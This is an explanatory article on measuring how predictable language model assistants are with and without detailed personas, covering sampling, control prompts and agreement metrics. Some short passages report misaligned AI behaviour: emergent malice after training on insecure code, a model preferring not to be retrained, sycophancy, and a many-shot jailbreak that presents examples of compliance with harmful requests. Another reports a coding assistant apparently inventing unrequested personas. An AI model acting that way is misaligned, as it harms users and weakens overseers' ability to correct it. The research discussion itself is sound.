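# Behavioural metrics for comparing the predictability of language model assistants

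## What it means for an assistant to be predictable

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Some developers give their assistant a detailed character, with a name, traits, values and a manner of speaking, while others keep it as plain as they can. Behavioural metrics of predictability use only an assistant's answers to measure how consistently it behaves and how well people can predict what it will do. Testers can use these metrics to find out whether a detailed character makes an assistant more or less predictable than a plain one.

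Unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). An assistant can be unreliable in several ways: it can answer the same question differently an hour later, change its answer when the question is reworded, or do something nobody expected. An assistant's character might reduce one of these problems while making another worse.

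### How a model produces an answer

An assistant runs on a large language model, which takes in text and computes a score for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives its length as roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure is called sampling, and each complete response it produces is called a draw. Because every token depends on all the tokens before it, a single different pick early on can make two draws quite different.

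Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the picks are. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a small $T$ stretches the gaps between scores and a large $T$ squashes them. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a database company's teaching material, works through a choice among three words. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 66.5% for "spaceman", 24.5% for "toy" and 9.0% for "friend". At 0.5 "spaceman" rises to 86.7%, and at 2 it falls to 50.6%. The order of the three words stays the same throughout, because dividing every score by the same number cannot lift one past another.

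At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so the output should never vary, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing. That small difference can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Rewriting the routines to keep the order fixed made all 1,000 completions identical but slowed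 the model down.

The other control is a random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed should lead to the same sequence of picks even at a higher temperature. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the resulting outputs as only "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that responses can differ even when the seed and every other setting match, and that the company changes the numerical set-up of its servers a few times a year.

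Commercial services are removing both controls. A developer who asked *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum reported that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer one lacks it. Anthropic dropped temperature from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and its *Model deprecations* advises developers to guide behaviour by prompting instead. Some other current reasoning models also reject non-default temperatures, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site. A tester of a current commercial model therefore usually cannot switch the randomness off, but can repeat the same prompt many times and estimate how the answers spread. Testers should arguably prefer this method anyway, since people use the assistant with its randomness on.

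### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next token in a vast body of books, articles, code and web pages. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. It is not yet good at following instructions, but it can serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model fill in the Assistant's turn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question to show the model what a helpful reply looks like.

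In post-training, the developer makes the arrangement permanent by running the model on many such dialogues and adjusting its parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful ones less so. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher.

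Afterwards, developers can adjust the assistant's behaviour mainly through the system prompt, the text they place before the conversation. It can be a single line, such as "Answer the user's questions", or several pages describing a character, such as Mara, a blunt retired ship's engineer who hates waste and never flatters anyone. Each test therefore evaluates a configuration, meaning one model together with everything that sets its behaviour in the test: the training variant, the system prompt and the sampling settings. A configuration is persona-rich if it includes an explicit character like Mara's, and persona-minimal if its only character comes from the model's training. "Persona-free" would be inaccurate, because post-training gives the assistant a manner and a set of preferences even before a developer writes a system prompt.

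### Three senses of predictability

A configuration gives answer $a$ to input $x$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$. Repeatability is how far its answers agree when the same input is repeated, which depends on how concentrated $p(a \mid x)$ is for that input. Invariance is how far they agree when $x$ is changed to an input $x'$ that differs only in ways that should not matter, such as wording, so measuring it means comparing $p(a \mid x)$ with $p(a \mid x')$. Forecastability is how well a person can predict what the assistant will do, so it depends on the configuration, the forecaster and what the forecaster has had a chance to learn. For example, a developer may be able to predict an assistant's behaviour much better than a new customer can.

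An assistant that refuses every request is perfectly predictable in all three senses. It refuses each time a prompt is repeated, it still refuses when the prompt is reworded, and an observer can quickly learn to predict that it will refuse. A comparison based on predictability alone would rank this assistant first, even though it is useless.

An assistant's repeatability can differ from how well people can forecast its answers. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of answering yes to each question of a certain kind. The probability that two draws on the same question agree is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so its repeatability is mediocre, but someone who has learnt the rate can give exactly the right odds for a new question. Now suppose the assistant always says yes to 80% of the questions and always says no to the rest. Its repeatability is perfect, but foreseeing its answer to a particular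 question requires knowing which group the question belongs to. If the "no" questions are the ones about medicines, a forecaster will soon learn to tell. If nothing visible distinguishes them, the forecaster can still only give 80% odds of a yes on a question they have not seen answered.

Repeatability also does not guarantee invariance, which means behaving the same way when a request is reworded. The repaired Qwen set-up always gave the same completion to the same prompt, but it might still respond differently to a paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An assistant that always complied with the first and always refused the second would have a repeatability of 1 on each wording but no agreement between them. When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, most coped well with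 tool failures and changed data formats, but the models differed a good deal in how much paraphrasing the instructions disrupted them.

Researchers do not share a vocabulary for these properties. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency, with some definitions contradicting each other. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows them in reducing it to whether the system is correct when it is confident. This is useful to know, but it differs from forecastability. An assistant that claims 90% confidence in everything and fails at every long sum has poor confidence estimates, but a user who knows it fails at long sums can still foresee those failures.

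### Accuracy and safety are separate questions

An assistant that always gives the boiling point of water as 50°C, however the question is worded, is stable and predictable but wrong. Novikova and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a model may be internally consistent but factually incorrect.

An accuracy score doesn't show how consistently an agent behaves. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts at a set of ten tasks. The first solves the same six tasks on every run and fails the other four. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run. They have the same average accuracy, but a user can plan around only the first agent's failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency, which is $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. The first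 agent scores 1, because consistent failures count as much as consistent successes. The second scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

In tests covering 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed quickly but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The suggested explanation is that a more capable model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. If that is right, a tester who compares one model with a character to a stronger model without one will mostly measure the difference between the models.

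Another reason to measure safety separately is that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share, as Rabanser and colleagues warn. Its consistency then makes the harm more regular. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Safety and consistency can even conflict. Novikova and colleagues note that a model may be less consistent in order to stay safe. Variation is not always a fault, since a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones.

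### What a character might do to predictability

Two expectations about character pull in opposite directions, and the measurements exist largely to test them.

One hopeful view is that a coherent character lets people infer what an assistant will do in situations where they have never seen it act. People do this with each other all the time, and personality psychologists closely link how consistently a person behaves to how predictable they are. The fullest statement of this idea for language models is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah published on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026. They acknowledged that many others had already discussed its parts. According to this theory, a language model is something like an author who can write a huge range of characters, and a user of an AI assistant is in effect talking to one of them.

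*The persona selection model* formalises post-training as roughly Bayesian updating. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, such as real people, fictional characters and robots from films. Each post-training episode, an input $x$ with a desired reply $y$, is evidence about which persona the Assistant is. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ gain weight, and rival hypotheses lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the version of the Assistant that appears also depends on chance and the content of the conversation. On this account, one predicts the assistant's behaviour by asking what the Assistant character would do.

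Some of the evidence for the theory comes from odd side effects of training. Models that researchers trained to slip insecure code into simple programming tasks began to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, giving the United States 38 states. The theory explains these results by supposing that the sort of character who does the one thing probably does the other. When the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training did not produce a malicious assistant, presumably because writing bad code on request is weak evidence of anyone's character. Assistants also talk like the humans in their training data. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the models that represent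 traits such as sycophancy. These patterns are active on human characters in ordinary text, and strengthening them changes the Assistant's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues claim that knowing the Assistant's psychology helps to predict how it will act in unseen situations. In their example, someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful queries can work out that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

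The theory leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour it covers. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask and the model behind it has goals of its own, so studying the mask could mislead. At the other, the model is more like an operating system, with no aims beyond running the character. Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with the theory. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then corrected itself in the next line. One guess is that the model was trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary, adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future assistants less like any persona in the pre-training text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an outside critique, calls persona theory an incomplete model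 of how AI already behaves.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, the reader said, so the theory would also have seemed right if the training had left the model harmless. Surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence. One of the authors replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious, that a harmless result would never have counted in the theory's favour, and that the bird names are even harder to explain away, which the critic partly conceded. The author's argument about the bird names seems stronger than the critic's. But only a test in which people commit to their forecasts first can show that knowing an assistant's character helps them predict its behaviour, rather than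 just explain it afterwards.

If the persona selection model is right, a persona-minimal configuration also has a persona, the one post-training selected. The theory therefore does not by itself imply that Mara will be easier to predict than the plain assistant. That conclusion needs two further premises, both plausible: that her description narrows the range of characters the language model might enact, and that people reading the description draw the same inferences from it as the language model does.

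On a pessimistic view, giving an assistant a character makes it less predictable, because every trait in a system prompt can fade over a long conversation, be exploited by a user, or conflict with an instruction. For example, a warm persona might give way to an upset user, and a stubborn one might ignore the developer's rule about keeping replies short. Marks and colleagues give some support to this worry, since they argue that the conversation so far keeps reshaping the distribution over Assistants. They use this to explain one known attack, in which a prompt packed with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gives overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. If contradictory beliefs about a character can lead to a muddled answer to 3 + 5, a long description whose traits do not quite fit together could plausibly lead to more such muddles.

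The hopeful expectation is mainly about forecastability, and the pessimistic one is mainly about repeatability and invariance, so both can be true of the same assistant. For example, a persona-minimal configuration might answer yes in 95% of draws on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and in 5% of draws on the other half, with no visible difference between the halves. Two draws on the same question agree with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, but a person predicting its answer to a new question is right only 50% of the time. A persona-rich configuration might instead give the answer that suits its character in 80% of draws on every question. Its draws agree with probability only 0.68, but a person who knows the character is right 80% of the time. The persona-minimal configuration is therefore much more repeatable but much less forecastable. Averaging the two figures for each configuration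 gives 0.70 for the persona-minimal one and 0.74 for the persona-rich one, which makes them look almost equally predictable.

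## Building two configurations that differ only in persona

A model with an empty system prompt still has a default persona, which post-training selected, according to Marks and colleagues. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links that persona to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. A test can therefore only compare a stronger persona with a weaker one.

The default also differs between models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) told three small open models to adopt one of two traits without naming it. A judge model then guessed from the reply which trait the model had chosen. They repeated this thousands of times with about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The three rankings had an average correlation of only 0.44. Qwen 2.5 7B tended to choose methodical and formal traits, while Gemma 3 4B tended to choose excitable and even anxious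 ones.

Comparing two companies' products does not test persona. If a chatty companion app changes its answers more often than a rival's plain assistant, the cause may be the persona, but it may also be the underlying model, its post-training, its sampling settings or its tools. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) put 110 two-way choices to models from nine laboratories and scored how closely two sets of answers matched, with 1 meaning identical choice probabilities on every question. A model tested twice scored 0.979 against itself, while unrelated models scored about 0.89 against each other. The hosting company may also matter. When two providers served the same model version, its majority answers agreed at a rate of only 0.925. A tester should therefore take one model from one provider and add the persona to it.

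### Three ways to give a model a persona

The easiest way to change the persona is with a system prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the tester only has to keep the model version, sampling settings, tools and conversation the same in both configurations. Alternating between the two during the test also helps, because any change on the provider's servers then affects both. The prompt text still differs, and can differ in several ways at once, so the test needs control arms.

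A developer can instead fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the assistant in character, so that the persona remains when the prompt is empty. Maiya and colleagues began with about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They had a larger model answer questions while following these statements, and trained the smaller model to favour those replies over its own. They then trained the smaller model on 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself in character.

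The original model is a poor control for a fine-tuned one, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) dealt with this by rewriting the replies in a set of real conversations twice, once warmly and once coldly, and training models on each version. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the set contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, and both kinds of training used identical settings. The warm models made more errors than the originals, but the cold ones did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone does not explain the errors. The control is imperfect, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, because the warm and cold replies may differ in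 more than warmth. The cold style is also direct, concise and unemotional, which makes it quite close to the persona of Mara, the blunt ship's engineer. A test of persona in general would therefore need a third version of the replies, as plain as the tester can make it.

Two training runs on the same data also produce slightly different models, because the software shuffles the examples and usually starts some parameters at random values. Suppose a tester measures the flip rate after pushback, which is the share of answers that change when a user disputes them. Three persona-rich models trained with different seeds have rates of 12%, 15% and 21%, and three plain ones have 14%, 17% and 19%. A tester who trained only one of each might get 12% and 19% and report a 7-point benefit from the persona. The averages are 16% and 16.7%, which is no clear difference.

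The remaining method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. The tester records the activations, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next, on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that bring out its opposite or no trait. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector $v$. While the model is answering, the software adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$:

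$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ affects both how visible the persona is and how much sense the replies make. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a small Llama model towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the target trait became more visible at first and then faded, while the replies became steadily less coherent and less relevant. Averaged over all trials, the steered replies scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while two models with prompted personas scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. A heavily steered Mara might therefore give a different answer each time because the model was rambling. The tester should fix $\alpha$ in advance, report it and check that the replies still make sense. Adding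 a vector of the same length in a random direction is a useful control. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

The same description can have different effects depending on how the tester delivers it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares using the same texts as system prompts with using them to derive steering vectors. The two methods ranked the texts in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.62), but prompting appeared to affect behaviour, relative to self-reports, somewhat more than steering did. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried producing warmth with a system prompt, and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than with fine-tuning. A result for a prompted Mara may therefore not hold for a fine-tuned one.

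### The control arms

Adding a 400-word description of a persona named Mara to an empty system prompt gives the model a longer input, a name, an occupation, a temperament and some new instructions. If the model's behaviour changes, any of these could be the cause. Testers can separate their effects by running the same items under several different system prompts.

| Arm | What the system prompt contains |
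|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing |
| Neutral text | 400 words on an unrelated subject |
| Role label | "You are Mara, a retired ship's engineer." |
| Rules only | "Change an answer only if the user gives new evidence. Do not flatter the user." |
| Character only | Mara's history, tastes and way of talking |
| Rules and character | The same rules followed by the same description |

The neutral text is there because models react to almost any change in their input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded a single sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained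 significant when they compared those effects with the effects of harmless rewording. Their method can still detect real effects, since they used it to find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

The same problem arises with system prompts. Babu and colleagues asked models to describe their own preferences and then gave each model its description as a system prompt. The models' match with their original choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918, even though the prompts described their own preferences. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length had nearly as large an effect on average, so a tester who compared the descriptions only with no prompt would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to their content. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text or other length-matched control as standard for related studies that put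 worked examples in the prompt and look for changes inside the model. In those studies, the control requires one extra pass through the model per example.

Matching the length is easier than finding neutral text. The control prompts in *PsyAgent* (2026) averaged 513.92 tokens against 514.27 for the full persona prompts, but their content came from mismatched profiles and so may have given the model contradictory cues about its persona. An encyclopaedia passage avoids that problem, but it still has a tone that the model might pick up. Babu and colleagues used a text on ocean currents as well as unrelated prose in two styles and three lengths. Using several passages lets a tester see whether the choice of passage matters.

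A role label on its own shows how much of the effect comes from a name and an occupation. Some studies keep labels in every arm. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) has models play a game as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and keeps these labels when it removes the description of each role's identity and motives. That makes sense when the game needs the roles, but the result then covers only what the description adds to the label. The agents without a description are told only to act strategically. Unless the described agents get that instruction too, the comparison mixes the effect of the description with the effect of the instruction.

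### Separating the rules from the character

Most real persona prompts contain both character and rules. Mara's might say that she spent thirty years in engine rooms and also that she never changes an answer without new evidence. If she then resists pushback well, the rule may have done all the work. The way to find out is to cross the two factors, so that each appears with and without the other. Here are some invented flip rates after pushback:

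| | No character | Character |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 20% | 22% |
| **Rules** | 12% | 13% |

Comparing all four cells shows that the rules lower the flip rate and the character raises it. The rules lower it by 8 points without the character and by 9 points with it. The character raises it by 2 points without the rules and by 1 point with them. A developer who tested only the full prompt against an empty one would see the rate fall from 20% to 13% and wrongly credit Mara with the 7-point drop, which is the 8 points the rules remove minus the 1 point the character adds. Keeping the rules and deleting the biography would make the assistant slightly steadier.

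With 1,000 independent conversations in each cell, the difference between 12% and 13% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily be chance rather than an adverse effect of the character. The effect of the rules is several times larger than its standard error.

Prompt length can also confound this design, since the cell with both texts has the longest prompt. The tester can pad the prompts in the other three cells with neutral prose to the same number of tokens, and keep the wording and position of the rules the same wherever they appear.

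Deciding which sentences are rules is harder. "Mara never flatters anyone" describes a trait, but it can also act as an instruction. It is better to give each such trait a counterpart among the rules, such as "Do not flatter the user", than to delete these sentences from the character text, which would leave little more than a biography. The character-only cell will then contain some implicit instructions, but comparing the cell that has both texts with the rules-only cell shows what the character text adds once the model already has the same instructions in plain form.

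Babu and colleagues provide some evidence that rules and descriptions can have much the same effect. They wrote policies of about 150 words telling a model what to prefer, and had the model describe itself while following one. Giving other models the policy raised their match with the first model's choices by 0.198. Giving them the self-description, which the first model wrote without access to the test questions, raised it by 0.185. If a description can convey instructions this well, a persona-rich configuration may be steady because of preferences that a developer could have written as a short list.

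### One persona is not enough

A developer who tests Mara against a plain assistant learns only about Mara. To draw conclusions about persona-rich configurations in general, a tester has to sample several personas, because their effects vary widely. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and compared them with an empty persona and with 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant". The 30 wordings mostly scored close to the empty persona, while scores for the 162 personas varied more on every model and dataset. On one test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart. GPT-4 was much steadier, with a gap of 4.58 points averaged over three tests. These models are now old, and the scores measure accuracy rather than predictability, but a tester who tried only one persona on GPT-3.5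 could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they picked.

Some of this variation comes from details that should not matter. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some of their personas consisted of nothing but a name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour. If $M(p,T)$ is the model's accuracy on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $M(\varnothing,T)$ is its accuracy with no persona, they define robustness as

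$$\text{Rob}(T) = \min_{p}\,\big[M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)\big]$$

where $p$ ranges over the irrelevant personas. The ideal value is 0. Some models lost almost 30 percentage points, and irrelevant details had a significant effect on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the detail was a name or a colour. Larger models were not significantly more robust. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more.

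Taking the minimum exaggerates the typical harm, since the worst of twelve names will usually look bad even if names have no real effect. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also estimated the average effect of irrelevant personas across models and tasks and found a significant loss, so the problem isn't limited to a few names.

A test of predictability should therefore include versions of Mara that differ only in such details. Suppose the flip rate after pushback is 14% for the plain assistant and 9% for Mara, but giving her other names produces rates anywhere from 8% to 17%. Her apparent advantage might then be due to her name. The tester should vary the plain prompt in the same way, since a single wording of "You are a helpful assistant" may also produce an unusually high or low rate.

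The choice of personas determines what the result applies to. The eleven that Maiya and colleagues trained include an impulsive assistant that jumps to conclusions and a sycophantic one that always agrees. Both would probably do badly in a test of steadiness, because their descriptions come close to specifying unsteady behaviour. They belong in a study of every persona a model could adopt, but a company choosing a persona for its help desk would learn more from a sample of those it might use.

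Many studies have skipped these steps. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and found that some didn't test a condition without a persona and that 15 tested only OpenAI's models.

### Checking that the persona took hold

If Mara and the plain assistant turn out equally predictable, the reason may be that the model ignored Mara's description. Asking the assistant who it is would be too easy a test of this. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used either a system prompt or fine-tuning to have a large Llama model play historical figures such as Darwin. When asked about its name, birthplace and similar details, the model gave its assumed identity in 100% of replies with a system prompt and 98.4% with fine-tuning. Open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, showed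 a difference that these identity questions had missed. A judge model rated how far the open answers were in character from 0 to 100, and the prompted personas averaged 59.0 while the fine-tuned ones averaged 86.8.

Checks based on behaviour are more informative. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eleven personas had produced a reply, then told the models to stop role-playing. Models prompted with a persona often went back to replying like a generic assistant, while fine-tuned models were more likely to stay in character. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate replies from the warm models and the originals, and confirmed that the raters found the warm models warmer.

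A persona can also affect choices it was not meant to affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to simulate users who liked or disliked risk, and then to choose between, for example, a bright and a muted phone case. They measured how far the probability of each choice moved when only the attitude to risk (or, in other tests, to time) changed, and counted a shift of more than 0.15 as a failure. When the prompt stated a preference on the unrelated matter, such as colour, at most 3.6% of the test scenarios failed. When it stated that the user had no such preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% failed, depending on the model. Models could accurately report having no colour preference even when the attitude to risk affected the colour they chose, so their self-reports did not show whether the persona had stayed within its intended limits.

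These were simulated users, but an assistant's persona could leak in the same way. A check on Mara should show that she is blunter than the plain assistant and that her bluntness has not changed her answers to unrelated questions.

The tester should run these checks before the main test, on separate items, and use them to accept or reject a whole configuration. Dropping individual draws later because Mara slipped out of character would remove the kind of unpredictability the test is meant to measure, and would make any persona look stable.

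### Seventeen characters on one build

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes a testbed of seventeen characters drawn from film, television, philosophy and music. The characters share the same model, system architecture, tools, memory settings and chat interface, and differ only in their written descriptions. Each character answers the same 15 prompts on subjects such as problem solving, emotional support and ethical judgement.

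All the characters correctly answered the questions that had checkable answers, though their tone and humour differed sharply. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student added, unprompted, that the answer is different in computer arithmetic. A sceptical character and an earnest one mostly gave the same advice. When a user said a coworker kept taking credit for their work, both advised raising it calmly and directly with the coworker, and suggested nearly the same words for doing so. The sceptic also advised keeping evidence before going to a manager, which suits its description.

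This is a good design for isolating persona, but so far the evidence from it is thin. Each character answered each item only once, so any difference between characters could be ordinary variation between draws. The items were also all in a single conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones. The sceptical character remarked that it was going through a "lightning round" of scenarios and wondered whether it was being tested. Brennan and Cheong say that later runs use a fresh session for each item and repeat each item several times. The design also compares characters only with each other, so comparing persona-rich and persona-minimal configurations would require a plain assistant on the same build.

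A more basic problem occurred in a second system of theirs, which searches an archive using six personas. After they moved it to a new development environment, three of the personas had been replaced by ones that nobody had specified and that an AI coding assistant had apparently made up. A tester should therefore save the exact system prompt that reaches the model in every run and compare it with the intended one.

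### Which answers a persona may change

Mara and the plain assistant should agree on the boiling point of water, the safe dose of a medicine and whether to obey the developer's limit on reply length. They may disagree about whether to throw out a shabby kettle that still works. Before running the test, the tester should sort the items into those where both configurations should give the same answer and those where a persona may legitimately change it. Ideally, people who have not seen any of the answers should do the sorting.

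On items where both configurations should give the same answer, a difference between them is evidence of a fault in at least one. If the plain assistant gives the correct dose in 98% of draws and Mara gives it in 90%, the persona has lowered accuracy on a question it should not affect. The tester can also directly measure how often a draw from one configuration agrees with a draw from the other.

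That measure would be misleading on the kettle question. Suppose Mara says to keep the kettle in 90% of draws, and the plain assistant says to replace it in 90%. Two draws from the same configuration agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a draw from Mara agrees with a draw from the plain assistant with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The second figure is low because Mara hates waste, as her developer asked. The two configurations are equally repeatable, because repeatability depends only on the spread of answers within each one.

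The same item can have parts of both kinds. In Brennan and Cheong's decimal example, whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 in ordinary arithmetic has one right answer, but a character may choose whether to mention how computers handle it. The judge should label the two parts separately, or an extra remark will look like a change of answer.

Brennan and Cheong also warn that "consistency is not invariance", because a warm assistant should respond differently to a grieving user than to one planning a trip. The narrower sense of invariance used here already allows for this, since a user's grief is a change that should affect the response.

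The choice of items can still favour one configuration. Maiya and colleagues found that character training strengthened models' preferences for and against particular traits. A configuration with strong opinions will tend to give the same answers on the subjects they cover. If most of the persona-dependent items concern waste or flattery, Mara will look very repeatable because her description covers both. The set should include plenty of questions on which her description offers no guidance, such as which of two equally good novels to read first.

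## Measuring how answers vary across repeated runs and rewordings

A tester can measure repeatability by sending an assistant the same prompt many times and counting how often the answers match. To measure invariance, the tester repeats the procedure with several wordings of each question. Neither test is hard to run, but the results depend heavily on how many answers the tester samples, what counts as the same answer and whether the rewordings preserve the question's meaning.

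### Repeating one prompt

The tester fixes the configuration and the exact text of the prompt, then takes $k$ draws. Each draw needs a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, so that one answer cannot influence the next. A commercial service might also store a reply and return it when the prompt is repeated, which would make the assistant look perfectly repeatable. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, chose open models partly to avoid such hidden caches. After the draws, a judge reduces each response to an answer, such as "yes" or "no".

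Suppose a tester asks the plain assistant ten times whether a ten-year-old washing machine is worth repairing, and it says yes in eight draws and no in two. If $n_a$ is the number of draws that give answer $a$, the simplest measure is agreement with the commonest answer:

$$M = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80$$

Pairwise agreement estimates the probability that two draws give the same answer. The tester counts the matching pairs among all the pairs of different draws:

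$$A = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{k(k-1)} = \frac{8\times 7+2\times 1}{10\times 9} = \frac{58}{90} \approx 0.64$$

Squaring and adding the observed shares would give $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, which is too high on average because it also pairs each draw with itself. That figure would be right only if the assistant's true chance of a yes were known to be exactly 80%. With that true chance, some ten-draw tests would split eight to two and score 0.64, others nine to one and score 0.80, and the scores would average 0.68 over many tests.

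Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

$$H = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k}\log_2\frac{n_a}{k} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Entropy is 0 when every draw agrees and 1 bit when two answers are equally common, and it can exceed 1 bit when there are more than two answers. If the two dissenting draws had been one "no" and one "it depends", agreement with the most common answer would still be 0.80 and pairwise agreement would fall to 0.62, but entropy would rise to 0.92 bits. Entropy is therefore useful when a tester cares how many different answers an assistant might give.

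The tester computes these figures for each item and averages them. A fourth measure, the any-change share, is the share of items on which at least one draw differs from the rest. It suits uses where a single odd answer could cause harm, such as advice about medicines.

Some runs may produce no usable answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a test that uses ten random seeds per question and records the variation as undefined, rather than zero, when fewer than two replies are valid. Otherwise, a model that refused every time would appear to have a perfectly stable opinion. A tester can also count refusal as an answer, as measures such as the Safety Stability Index do.

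### More draws find more changes

The any-change share grows with the number of draws. If an assistant gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ draws is $1-0.95^k$. This chance is 23% with 5 draws and 64% with 20, and it reaches 95% at 59. A tester who ran Mara 20 times per item and the plain assistant 5 times could conclude that Mara was nearly three times as changeable, even if the two were identical. Both configurations therefore need the same $k$.

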